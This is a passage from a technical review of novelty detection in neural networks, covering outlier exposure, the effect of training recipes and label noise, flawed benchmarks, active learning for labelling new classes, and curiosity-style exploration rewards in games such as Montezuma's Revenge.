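where x is a familiar picture with label y, x′ is an outlier, f is the network and ℓ is cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The target u gives every known class the same probability, and α sets the weight of the outliers. With two classes, the loss on an outlier is 0.69 if the network gives each class 50%, and 2.31 if it gives one class 99%. Training therefore pushes the network toward even probabilities on outliers, and a logit-based score can then detect them.

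Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, three times each. The outliers were everyday objects from the TIN-597 collection. Outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. The OpenOOD results showed the same pattern.

Accuracy fell by more than ten points under covariate shift, which the experiment tested with blurred or noisy CIFAR-10 pictures and with pictures of the same classes from other collections. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to teaching the network to be unsure about a large range of inputs. They tested only one combination of network and outliers, so the size of the loss may differ for others. Still, the experiment shows that a user may have to choose between a network that flags unusual inputs and one that classifies them accurately.

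Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class but failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines than cups.

### Changing the training recipe

The results so far come from networks that differ in several ways at once. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept the architecture and training data fixed and varied only the training method. They tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet, using eight unfamiliar datasets. Some versions were trained on distorted or blended pictures, some on pictures altered to cause mistakes, and some with longer and more elaborate schedules.

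Earlier studies had suggested that more accurate classifiers are also better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Krumpl and colleagues found that this held only up to the accuracy of the standard network, about 76%. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. The second figure is so close to zero that it suggests extra accuracy stopped helping rather than did harm. The positive correlation below 76% comes mostly from adversarially trained networks, so it may partly reflect a peculiarity of that training method.

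Detectors differ widely in ways that average scores don't show. Krumpl and colleagues found that the type of unfamiliar data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector accounted for 21%, far more than either did alone. This share rose to 33% when they left out the near-OOD datasets, on which most detectors do badly.

Some training recipes change the properties that detectors rely on. Blending pairs of training pictures, for example, compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logit, so familiar and unfamiliar pictures overlap more. ReAct, which caps unusually large features, worked at or near its best on the standard network and lost much of its advantage on others. GRAM, a score based on statistics from many layers, averaged only 1.7 points of AUROC lower on the other networks than on the standard one. Researchers who test a new detector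 on one standard network may therefore be tuning it to that network's training. The study covers only one architecture in detail, although a smaller check on vision transformers gave similar results.

### Wrong labels in the training data

In *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024), Humblot-Renaux and colleagues studied another factor, label noise, which is wrong labels on some training examples. It makes the classifier less accurate. Krumpl and colleagues report that this study also found a link between detection and accuracy, on a small-scale benchmark with several datasets and architectures. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggested that detectors might mainly separate correctly classified pictures from the rest, and so confuse misclassified familiar pictures with unfamiliar ones. If so, label noise would worsen detection because the classifier would misclassify more familiar pictures.

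Krumpl and colleagues tested this explanation on their 56 networks by calculating separate AUROCs for the familiar pictures that each network classified correctly and those it got wrong.

| Score | Correctly classified vs unfamiliar | Misclassified vs unfamiliar | Correctly classified vs misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
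| GRAM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The explanation fits softmax probability well but doesn't fit GRAM at all. GRAM detected unfamiliar pictures equally well in both comparisons, and its scores contained no information about whether the classifier had made a mistake.

### Changing the colour of an object

Anthony and colleagues changed the appearance of the unfamiliar object instead of the network. Across seven benchmarks, most of the 40 detectors they tested were better at detecting objects that resembled the part of the picture the classifier relied on. They named this the Invisible Gorilla effect, after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes often failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit. For a skin-lesion classifier, the Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Failing to detect dissimilar ink matters because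 the classifier's accuracy fell by 20 points on pictures with purple ink and 9 points on those with black ink.

The clearest evidence of a cause comes from chest X-rays. Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and then added small squares of varying brightness to new X-rays. Detection with the Mahalanobis score was about 6% worse for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When they darkened the hearts in all the training X-rays and trained new networks, detection was instead about 4% worse for the brightest squares. The squares were the same in both tests, so the reversal must have come from the change in the training X-rays.

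When the object's colour was unlike the lesions, feature-based detectors lost 7.1 points of AUROC on average, while detectors based on the classifier's output lost 1.5. Anthony and colleagues suggest that colour differences lie mainly along directions in which the features of familiar images already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis score divides by that variance, so it gives these differences little weight. Consistent with this explanation, removing the five directions most sensitive to colour reduced the gap for several detectors. The team chose the directions using pictures of colour charts and tested the correction on pictures of ink, so it carried over to another kind of object. Varying the colours of the training pictures did not reliably help, and strong variation lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

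Li and colleagues found a related effect on ImageNet. As they gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis score with one that treats all directions alike, the matrix described the familiar features less accurately, but the score got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images.

### Errors in the tests themselves

A poor result can also come from a faulty test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector for scanned documents that had an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than guessing. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, but the network had trained on memos, and the sample that defined "familiar" for the detector also contained them. The detector correctly gave memos low novelty scores, which the test counted as errors. After Balachandran retrained the network without memos, the AUROC for memos was 0.911. Two simpler detectors improved from 0.555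 to 0.937 and from 0.634 to 0.924.

When a test contains such a mistake, a classifier given the correct answers can separate the supposedly unfamiliar class almost perfectly, while every detector does badly. Balachandran checked for this pattern in 20 deliberately faulty tests and 32 sound ones, and correctly identified 18 of the faulty tests and 31 of the sound ones. Among 24 standard pairs of image datasets, the pattern appeared only for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, a hard pair that contains no such mistake. The fault therefore seems rare in standard image benchmarks, although the evidence comes from a single-author preprint.

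A more common fault is that the unfamiliar test set contains familiar objects. Balachandran cites earlier work on ImageNet benchmarks, which found that more than half the pictures in some unfamiliar sets showed objects from familiar classes. A detector that accepts these pictures is correct but gets a worse FPR95. The NINCO dataset, whose creators inspected every picture, was a response to this problem.

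Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, found the reverse fault, unfamiliar objects in the familiar test set. They started with 2,597 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures that an earlier project could not assign to any of the thousand classes. Two people examined each picture, with help from a language model and reverse image search, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found that 962 pictures showed a familiar class, 980 were too ambiguous to label, and 655 showed something outside the thousand classes. One of the 655 showed a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray.

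These 655 pictures are very difficult for detectors. With a strong classifier and the best of 21 detectors for each dataset, FPR95 was 65% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, compared with 17% on NINCO. No combination of model and detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested had an FPR95 below 51% there. The difference from other datasets is smaller in AUROC, which was 0.84 on Fi-ImageNet-1k and 0.83 on an older dataset of 50,000 pictures.

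The pictures are difficult partly because they were selected from those that had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet. They are unfamiliar only in that they show classes that are not on the list. They came from the same source as the familiar pictures, and the training set probably contains similar mistakes. A network may have learned from other small fish labelled as electric rays, for example. In that case, a low novelty score accurately reflects the picture's source, even though the classifier has no correct label for it.

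### Unfamiliar inputs and likely errors

Many users want a detector so that they can avoid acting on a classifier's wrong answers. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that these users should measure how well the detector catches wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs. A classifier can be right about an unfamiliar input, such as a brighter version of a familiar picture, and wrong about a familiar one.

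To measure the difference, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector from each picture's true source. They tested it with two networks and 27 unfamiliar datasets, which contained new classes, altered pictures or adversarial attacks. When the unfamiliar pictures showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests, because those errors were on familiar pictures. In tests with altered pictures or attacks, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many unfamiliar pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. The networks are old and small, but better detectors could not change the result, because the simulated one made no mistakes about which pictures were unfamiliar.

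The share of errors such a detector misses depends heavily on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a classifier labels 92% of familiar pictures correctly and necessarily mislabels every picture of a new class. On 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar pictures, it makes 80 + 1,000 = 1,080 errors, and a perfect OOD detector catches the 1,000 on unfamiliar pictures, or 93%. With only ten unfamiliar pictures per 1,000 familiar ones, the classifier makes 90 errors and the detector catches ten, or 11%.

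The ranking of detectors also depends on the aim. Guérin and colleagues compared six real detectors and found that the best ones at recognising unfamiliar inputs were not always the best at catching errors. GRAM was an extreme case. It detected unfamiliar pictures well but was no better than guessing at finding misclassified familiar ones. A user who wants to avoid wrong answers might therefore prefer softmax probability. GRAM would be the better choice for a system meant to discover new things, because a familiar picture that the classifier got wrong isn't new.

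### Replies in defence of detectors

One reply to Li and colleagues is that modern networks now learn from many classes. Li and colleagues agree that training on many varied pictures generally helps. Among the 54 networks they compared, those first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, did much better on ImageNet-OOD than others of similar accuracy. But the pictures in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already trained on the supposedly new classes. The same problem affects the FPR95 of 19% that Rozumnyi and colleagues report on ImageNet-OOD for their strong classifier, which had also trained on ImageNet-21K. As with CLIP, such results are weak evidence about how well networks detect things that were also missing from the broad training.

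Another reply is that designers can often describe the unfamiliar inputs they expect. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested this with eight vision-language models. Their detectors compared each picture with the names of the familiar classes and with a list of other names. They flagged the picture as unfamiliar if the other names fitted better.

| Other names on the list | Average FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k |
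|---|---|
| None (best score based on familiar names only) | 78% |
| Words from a general dictionary | 75% |
| Close relatives of each familiar class, suggested by a language model | 59% |
| The correct names of the unfamiliar objects | 14% |

The method in the last row is not a usable detector, because it requires the answers in advance. Its result shows that the models' picture vectors contained most of the necessary information, and that the detectors mainly lacked a good list of alternatives. This supports Li and colleagues' diagnosis, since familiar data alone were not enough. It also suggests that supplying such a list could help where the possible surprises are fairly predictable. Li and colleagues doubt that they are predictable in applications such as driving, where each unfamiliar situation may be different.

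A third reply is to make narrower claims about what detectors can do. In 19 valid tests, Balachandran compared the best detector with a classifier that had been given the correct answers. The gap in AUROC was 0.001 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, between 0.02 and 0.10 in most near-OOD tests, and 0.29 in the hardest. Detectors can thus come close to the best available result in some settings, though not in all. Krumpl and colleagues similarly limit their advice, considering the methods that rank highest on established benchmarks typically reliable for networks with standard training. For networks with more elaborate training, they recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, or a separate test on the network in question.

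## Experiments on choosing which unfamiliar examples to label

After a detector flags a new kind of object, people have to label some examples before the classifier can learn to recognize it, and labels are expensive. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 price of $6.40 for accurately outlining the contents of one image. Active learning aims to reduce the number of labels needed by having the system choose which examples people label. The standard loop has four steps.

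1. Train a classifier on a small labelled set.
2. Score every example in a large unlabelled pool.
3. Pay people to label the examples that a selection rule picks from those scores.
4. Add them to the training set, retrain, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Experiments usually simulate the labeling instead of using human labelers. As Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag (2026) explain in *The Speed-up Factor*, researchers take a dataset that already has labels, hide them, and reveal each label when the selection rule being tested picks that example. They then compare the rule with random choice from the same pool.

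### What each selection rule measures

Uncertainty sampling picks the examples with the lowest maximum softmax probability or the highest entropy. Novelty detectors score inputs with the same quantities, so both methods can miss unfamiliar inputs that the classifier labels confidently. For example, if the classifier confidently labels a picture of a dog as a truck, uncertainty sampling won't select the picture, and nobody will correct the label.

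Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), introduced in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), picks the examples on which plausible settings of the model's parameters disagree most. Its score is I(y; θ), the epistemic part of a Bayesian classifier's uncertainty. If every plausible setting gives a blurred picture a 50% chance of showing a cat, an entropy rule ranks the picture highly, but BALD scores it 0 because the settings agree. BALD gives a high score to a picture if some settings make a cat very likely and others make it very unlikely, because the label would show which settings are wrong. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that BALD ignores which inputs users want predictions for, so it can use labels to learn about parameters that matter little for those predictions.

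Sener and Savarese (2017) proposed core-set selection in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, choosing examples so that every other example in the pool has a labelled one nearby in feature space. The common greedy version repeatedly picks the example farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour, in effect recomputing a nearest-neighbour novelty score after each choice. Suppose the features are positions on a line, the only labelled example is at 0, and the pool has examples at 4, 9.9 and 10. Picking the two highest initial novelty scores would select 10 and 9.9, which are nearly identical. The greedy version picks 10 and then 4, because 9.9 is only 0.1 from the example already chosen.

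BADGE, from *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (2019), combines uncertainty and diversity. It treats the classifier's most probable label ŷ as correct and calculates how training on the example would change the last layer. This gives a vector with one block per class. In the notation of *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling* (2020), slightly simplified, the block for class i is

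g_i = (p_i − 1[i = ŷ]) h,

where p_i is the probability of class i, h is the list of features, and 1[i = ŷ] equals 1 for the most probable class and 0 for the others. With two classes at 50% each, the whole vector is 0.71 times as long as h. At 90% and 10%, it is only 0.14 times as long. After its first pick, BADGE draws examples at random with probability proportional to the squared distance from the nearest vector it has already picked. Uncertain examples have long vectors that tend to lie far apart, while a near-duplicate of an earlier pick has almost no chance.

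### How a detector raises the yield

These rules choose examples to improve the classifier, and any new classes they find are a by-product. A detector can search for new classes directly, and it can save a lot of work even when most of its flags are false. Suppose a pool of 10,000 pictures contains 100 of a new class, and a detector flags 95% of these and 5% of the other 9,900. It flags 95 + 495 = 590 pictures, of which 16% show the new class. People who label 100 of the flagged pictures, chosen at random, will find about 16 of the new class, compared with about one if they choose 100 at random from the whole pool.

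| Pictures of the new class in the pool | Flagged, new class | Flagged, familiar | Found with 100 labels on flagged pictures | Found with 100 random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 499.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

When the new class is ten times rarer, finding one example takes about 54 labels instead of six, and 98% of the detector's flags are false. However rare the class is, labeling flagged examples is never more than 19 times as efficient as labeling random ones, because that is the ratio of the detector's true-positive rate to its false-positive rate (0.95/0.05).

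These figures are also optimistic for unfamiliar pictures that closely resemble familiar ones. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best detectors missed 65% of unfamiliar pictures at the same false-alarm rate. If the pool contained 100 unfamiliar pictures, such a detector would flag 35 of them along with 495 familiar ones, and labeling 100 of the flagged pictures would find about seven unfamiliar ones.

### How large the gain over random choice is

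Most active-learning experiments measure the classifier's performance after a given number of labels. Kath and colleagues summarise the result as a speed-up factor, the number of labels a selection rule needs divided by the number random choice needs for the same performance. A lower factor is better, despite the name, and a factor above 1 means that the rule needs more labels than random choice.

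Comparing only the final results can hide a gain. Suppose accuracy after x labels is 0.9(1 − e^(−x/b)), where b is 600 for random choice and 300 for a selection rule. The rule then needs half as many labels to reach a given accuracy, a speed-up factor of 0.5. After 300 labels, accuracy is 0.35 with random choice and 0.57 with the rule. After 3,000 labels, it is 0.894 and 0.900. Once the whole pool is labeled, both methods have the same training set, so the gain is zero.

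The gain also varies between datasets. *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026) reports that on one tabular dataset, BADGE and entropy often improved faster than random choice early on, and random choice stayed behind. On a small image dataset all methods performed similarly, and on traffic signs random choice eventually did about as well as BADGE. In one of Kath and colleagues' own experiments, with pictures of everyday objects, an uncertainty rule needed more labels than random choice.

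*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review, lists three conditions in which rules for choosing examples may do no better than random choice: very few initial labels, large batches, and a shift in the data. With few labels, the classifier's uncertainty is unreliable. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) found that on CIFAR-100 a rule that picks typical examples gained most at first, while rules that cover the feature space did better later. A system that looks for the least familiar examples from the start may therefore use its first labels poorly.

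Gonsior and colleagues ran about 4.6 million combinations of settings to find out why published comparisons of selection rules disagree. The combinations covered 92 datasets, three types of model, six batch sizes and 28 implementations of selection rules. Rankings based on fewer than about 2,000 randomly chosen combinations varied widely, while those based on 4,000 or more mostly agreed with the full experiment. Five of the 17 earlier studies they list used fewer than 1,000 combinations. Results also depended on the software, since the performance of two implementations of the same rule, QUIRE, had a correlation of only 44.5%. The datasets were small and the models simple, so the thresholds may not apply to large neural networks.

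The random baseline is noisy. The biodiversity review cites differences of up to 13% between studies that used random choice with the same dataset and settings, so a single random run can make a useless rule look good. The baseline can also be too weak. In *nnActive* (2025), a test on three-dimensional medical scans, many rules beat plain random choice, which rarely picked regions containing small organs. Most rules did not reliably beat random choice that favoured regions containing the structures of interest, so much of the apparent gain could come from avoiding empty regions.

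### Groups of examples that a model cannot learn

Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested eight selection rules on networks that answer questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, the rules generally did no better than random choice and sometimes did worse. The result held for initial labelled sets containing 5% to 50% of the pool.

To find the cause, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a network on the whole pool and recorded the probability it gave each correct answer as training progressed. For 25–30% of the examples, this probability stayed low throughout, meaning the network never learned them. They inspected 100 such examples from each of two datasets, and all of them fell into a few groups. Some questions required reading text in the picture or knowing facts the picture didn't show. Others required several steps of reasoning or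 had more than one correct answer, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects.

The selection rules picked many of these examples early and moved to easier ones only as fewer remained. Uncertainty rules chose them because the network's predictions for them were uncertain, and training on their labels did not reduce that uncertainty. Similarly, an agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck in front of a screen of static because it cannot learn to predict it. Core-set selection chose the examples because their features differed from those of the labelled examples.

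Karamcheti and colleagues then removed the examples with the lowest product of average probability and variability during training. With half the pool removed, the rules needed a third to a half as many labels as random choice. The gain was smaller when they removed a quarter of the pool, and smallest when they removed a tenth. This is good evidence that the unlearnable groups caused much of the failure. But those groups made up at most 30% of the pool, so at least two fifths of the removed half came from outside them. The method also requires labels for the whole pool, so it isn't a remedy for the failure.

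Which examples are unlearnable depends on the model. The networks in this study could not read text, but many current vision-language models can. A better model would still not help with a question that has several correct answers, because that uncertainty comes from the data.

### Pools that contain irrelevant classes

An example can also be learnable but useless for the task. *SAMOSA* (2025) describes a mammal classifier whose unlabelled pool includes pictures of birds. A rule that selects unfamiliar pictures will waste labels on the birds.

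One remedy is to filter the pool first. *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (2026) discards examples with high energy as probable members of unknown classes, then selects informative examples from the rest. It reports better results than existing methods on four datasets. Such a filter would defeat a search for new classes, because it discards the images most likely to contain them. *Revisiting Unknowns* (Zong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the irrelevant examples that people label by accident, training the classifier on them so that it gets better at separating the known classes from everything else.

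*Joint Out-of-Distribution Filtering and Data Discovery Active Learning* (Schmidt, Schenk and colleagues, 2025) addresses a harder case, in which the pool contains known classes, new classes that matter, and irrelevant data. For a self-driving car, a horse-drawn carriage might be a new class worth learning, while off-road scenes would be irrelevant. Their method, Joda, starts without a filter. Once people have marked some examples as irrelevant, Joda uses those examples for outlier exposure and sets an energy threshold to separate them from the other labelled examples. It then selects from the remaining pool using energy and distances between features, favouring classes with few labels. Schmidt and colleagues report higher accuracy than competing methods.

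In these experiments, the relevant new classes come from the same dataset as the known ones, while the irrelevant data are random noise or pictures from other datasets, so relevance depends on resemblance to the known classes. In practice, if the task covers only mammals, birds and pages of text are both irrelevant, even though birds look more like mammals. An important new object might also look like nothing in the training data. Novelty scores alone can't determine which new things matter, because that depends on what people want the system to do.

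### Selection with pretrained models

Large pretrained models provide good features from the start, which might make selection either more accurate or less necessary. Rostami (2026), of the company RAIC Labs, tested this with *FunnelAL*, a system that finds examples of a single class by narrowing the pool and then ranking the rest. With DINOv2 features, its performance on most datasets did not differ significantly from that of a simpler rule, which labels the examples that currently look most like the class. When 10% of the labels were wrong, FunnelAL had the highest F1 score, which accounts for both missed examples and false finds, on three of five datasets with DINOv2 and all five with CLIP. The simpler rule was more robust at higher error rates.

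*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied language models of up to seven billion parameters. Each model wrote several answers to a prompt, a judge picked the better answer in selected pairs, and training made the preferred answers more probable. An active rule for selecting pairs first chose the prompts with the most uncertain answers, then the pairs in which the model already had the strongest implicit preference for one answer. This rule had no consistent advantage over selecting pairs at random, and each round took about 20 times as long.

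The active rule did prevent some failures. With one safety judge, some runs of the small model Gemma-2B collapsed under random choice, which lowered its general benchmark scores by an average of 9.6 points, while under the active rule it lost almost nothing. Oh and colleagues suggest that random choice does well because the model itself generates every candidate answer, so the answers are close to what it has learned. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about pools with truly unfamiliar material. It also tested only one active rule, and other models supplied the judgements.

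### Finding a new class and learning it

Finding examples of a new class is useful only if they teach the classifier to recognise the rest of that class. In *Anomaly-ranked confirmation slows new-class learning*, Sasli and Coughlin (2026) held back known classes from benchmarks, used an energy score to find them, and added some of the found examples to the training set. The main tests used Gravity Spy (a collection of glitches in gravitational-wave detectors), CIFAR-100 and electrocardiograms. Sasli and Coughlin measured recognition as the share of new test examples that the retrained classifier identified at a 1% false-alarm rate.

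The systems learned less from the examples with the highest novelty scores than from random members of the same class. With 20 labels on Gravity Spy, recognition was 0.66 after training on the highest-scoring examples and 0.82 after training on random ones. On CIFAR-100, training on 20 high-scoring examples helped less than training on five random ones. This is probably because the detector flags the members that are easiest to learn. If the new class is foxes, it might flag foxes in snow and miss those that look like dogs, and ten pictures of foxes in snow do little to help the system recognize the others.

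Nobody can draw random examples from a class that hasn't been discovered, so Sasli and Coughlin also tested mixed streams with known classes and a second new class. Every label counted against the budget, whichever class it revealed. The table shows the results after 20 labels.

| Choice of examples to label | Gravity Spy: members found | Gravity Spy: recognition | CIFAR-100: members found | CIFAR-100: recognition |
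|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest novelty scores | 15.6 | 0.57 | 10.8 | 0.70 |
| Random choice among flagged examples | 12.9 | 0.66 | 7.2 | 0.72 |
| Detector first, then retrained classifier | 14.4 | 0.68 | 13.7 | 0.77 |

Choosing the highest-scoring examples found more members than choosing at random among the flagged examples, but recognition was lower. The best method used the detector only until it had found two members, then chose at random among the examples that the retrained classifier flagged as probable members. In a separate test without the mixed stream, switching from the detector to the classifier gave no comparable benefit on electrocardiograms, so it isn't a general solution.

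A new class also takes more labels to learn when it resembles known ones. For 21 kinds of glitch, Sasli and Coughlin replaced the three most similar known classes with the three least similar, and the median number of labels needed for 80% recognition fell from 4.3 to 1.6. A near-OOD class can thus be harder to learn both because the detector misses more of its members and because the classifier needs more labeled examples.

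### Labels that already exist

In nearly all these experiments, every label was already stored in a file, so each one was correct, immediately available and equally easy to obtain. A telescope survey, by contrast, may need another observation to identify an object, and a false alarm uses as much observing time as a discovery. Kath and colleagues found that only 57 of 306 papers testing selection rules measured even computing time. Gonsior and colleagues excluded settings that took more than five minutes per round, reasoning that annotators will wait about as long as a coffee break.

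Labelling errors do more harm when the new class is rare. In the example with 590 flagged pictures, suppose people recognise every picture of the new class but also assign 5% of the familiar pictures to it. After 100 labels, they will have about 16 correct examples of the new class and four wrong ones. If the class is ten times rarer, they will have about two correct examples and five wrong ones, so the classifier will learn the new class mostly from wrong examples.

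A held-back class is also easier to label than a real discovery, because its name and boundaries already exist. The first examples of something new may look like instrument faults or poor pictures, and experts may disagree about whether they belong together. Sasli and Coughlin acknowledge this difference and call for a test on future data that records the detector's rankings, all the resources used for each confirmation and how well the classifier later recognises the class.

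## Experiments with novelty rewards in games and simulated worlds

An agent that plays a video game from screen images rarely sees the same image twice, so it needs a novelty score instead of visit counts. Training with such a score repeats four steps.

1. The agent acts, then receives a new image and any task reward.
2. A separate model computes a novelty score for the image.
3. The agent adds the score, multiplied by a weight β, to the task reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more of the total.
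4. The separate model trains on the image, so similar images get lower scores from then on.

The fourth step shrinks the novelty bonus with repeated visits, whereas a detector in use normally keeps giving the same input the same score. If the bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, it is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. An agent therefore earns about 200 in total from visiting one place ten thousand times, but 10,000 from visiting ten thousand different places once each. As the whole environment becomes familiar, the task reward again dominates the agent's choices.

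### Counting images that never repeat

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to get a count from a density model, which assigns a probability to each possible image. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after one round of training on it. If the model simply kept a tally, and N of the n images so far had been identical to this one, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count,

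N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

A model that generalises can give fractional counts. If an image has a probability of 0.005 before the model trains on it and 0.01485 after, its pseudo-count is about 0.5. The agent may never have received this exact image, but it has received similar ones. Bellemare and colleagues used the bonus 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count. The bonus is 0.5 for a completely new image, 0.005 at a pseudo-count of 100 and 0.0005 at 10,000.

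The pseudo-count N is less sensitive than a density score to how the images are encoded. When the probabilities are small, N is close to 1/(ρ′/ρ − 1), where ρ and ρ′ are the model's densities for an image before and after training on it. Re-encoding the images multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, provided the model learns equally well from either encoding. An unfamiliar image with a high density can still count as new if training on it raises that density sharply.

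To check the method, Bellemare and colleagues used Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their program left the chicken at the bottom of the screen for 250,000 frames (single images of the game), walked it upward for the next 250,000, then repeated both phases. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time, grew with further crossings, and stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. But both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, and the ratio between them was wrong. The true counts by the end were about 140,000 for the starting position and 1,285 for the far side.

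Training the density model on an image must never lower that image's probability. According to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), the model must also learn more and more slowly. If each new image always moved the model's estimate 1% of the way toward that image, the formula would give N = 99ρ. An image that makes up a tenth of the agent's experience would then have a pseudo-count of about 10 even after a million visits, so its bonus would stop fading.

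A bonus can also fade too fast. Bellemare and colleagues prove that information gain, here the change in the model's beliefs about which density is correct, is at most 1/N. They cite an earlier proof that no bonus bounded by a multiple of 1/N can guarantee nearly optimal behaviour. A bonus of 1/N falls to 0.01 after 100 visits, while a bonus of 1/√N is still 0.1. An agent rewarded only for immediate information gain may therefore stop exploring a place before it has learned everything useful there.

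### Prediction error as a reward

Another approach is to reward the agent for reaching situations it predicted badly. An early example, *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (Stadie, 2015), trained a neural network to predict what would happen next in Atari games and gave the agent a bonus based on the network's prediction errors. Predicting a whole image is wasteful, though, because most of its pixels may have nothing to do with the agent.

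The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), from 2017, predicts features instead of pixels. One network converts each image s into a list of features φ(s). An inverse model receives the features of two successive images and has to work out which action came between them. Training it encourages the features to describe things that the agent's actions affect. Clouds moving past a window, for example, don't help to show whether a robot turned left, so the features can omit them. A forward model then predicts the next features from the current features and the action. The intrinsic reward is the squared error of that prediction,

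‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖².

If the model predicts the features (0.2, 0.9) and the actual features are (0.8, 0.1), the reward is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. After some training, the prediction might be (0.7, 0.2), and the reward for the same event falls to 0.02.

Random network distillation (RND), from 2018, computes its reward from two networks, without predicting the future. The target network f has random weights that never change, and a second network f̂ learns to reproduce its output. The reward for an image s is the squared error ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖². The target's output is meaningless, but it is always the same for the same image. Because f̂ is trained to match f only on images the agent has received, the error is usually large on unfamiliar ones.

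Suppose every room has its own feature, as in the earlier theory. The target outputs 1 in every room, the second network initially outputs 0, and each visit closes a tenth of the remaining gap for that room. The squared error in a room falls from 1 to 0.12 after ten visits and 0.015 after twenty, but stays at 1 in rooms the agent has never entered. Real networks use the same features for many images, so the error also falls in unvisited rooms that resemble familiar ones, even when the differences matter.

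### Memory, coverage and returning to old places

A novelty bonus that only fades can keep an agent from reaching unfamiliar places that lie beyond familiar ones. The agent may explore half a building, use up the bonus in the corridor to the other half, and then have no incentive to go back through it. Never Give Up, a method from 2020, adds a memory that is cleared at the start of each episode. The reward for an image is roughly one over the square root of the number of similar images in that memory, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 5 that depends on the RND error. In each new episode, the agent earns the basic reward again for a corridor it has crossed a thousand times, and up to five times as much for a room it has never entered. Because the basic reward never disappears, the method trains several policies with different weights β on the novelty reward, including one with β = 0 that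 maximizes only the task reward.

Entropy methods reward the agent for spreading its visits evenly. If p_i is the share of time it spends in state i, the entropy is −Σ p_i log p_i. An agent that spends 97% of its time in one of four rooms and 1% in each of the others has an entropy of 0.17, compared with the maximum of 1.39 for equal shares. With images, designers estimate entropy from the distance between each image's features and their nearest neighbours among other recent images. This uses the nearest-neighbour novelty score as a reward. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes entropy methods from curiosity methods because entropy methods reward broad coverage whether or not the agent can predict what it will find. An entropy reward can therefore keep an agent moving among places it already understands.

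Go-Explore, from 2019, separates returning to a known situation from exploring beyond it. It stores the situations the agent has reached, treating similar images as the same situation, and a way to get back to each. The agent returns to a promising one, explores from there, often with random actions, and stores anything new. In the chain of ten rooms, always returning to the farthest room would take about 20 random door choices on average, instead of over a thousand attempts from the start. The original version could return by reloading a saved state of the game, which a physical robot cannot do. When it did, it needed a second phase of training to produce a policy that works without reloading.

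### The record on one difficult game

For several years, the main test of these methods was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps. Points are rare, and the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any. Bellemare and colleagues report that most published agents scored close to zero on average and didn't find most of the first level's 24 rooms. With pseudo-counts, their agent learned to pass through 15 rooms within 50 million frames. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

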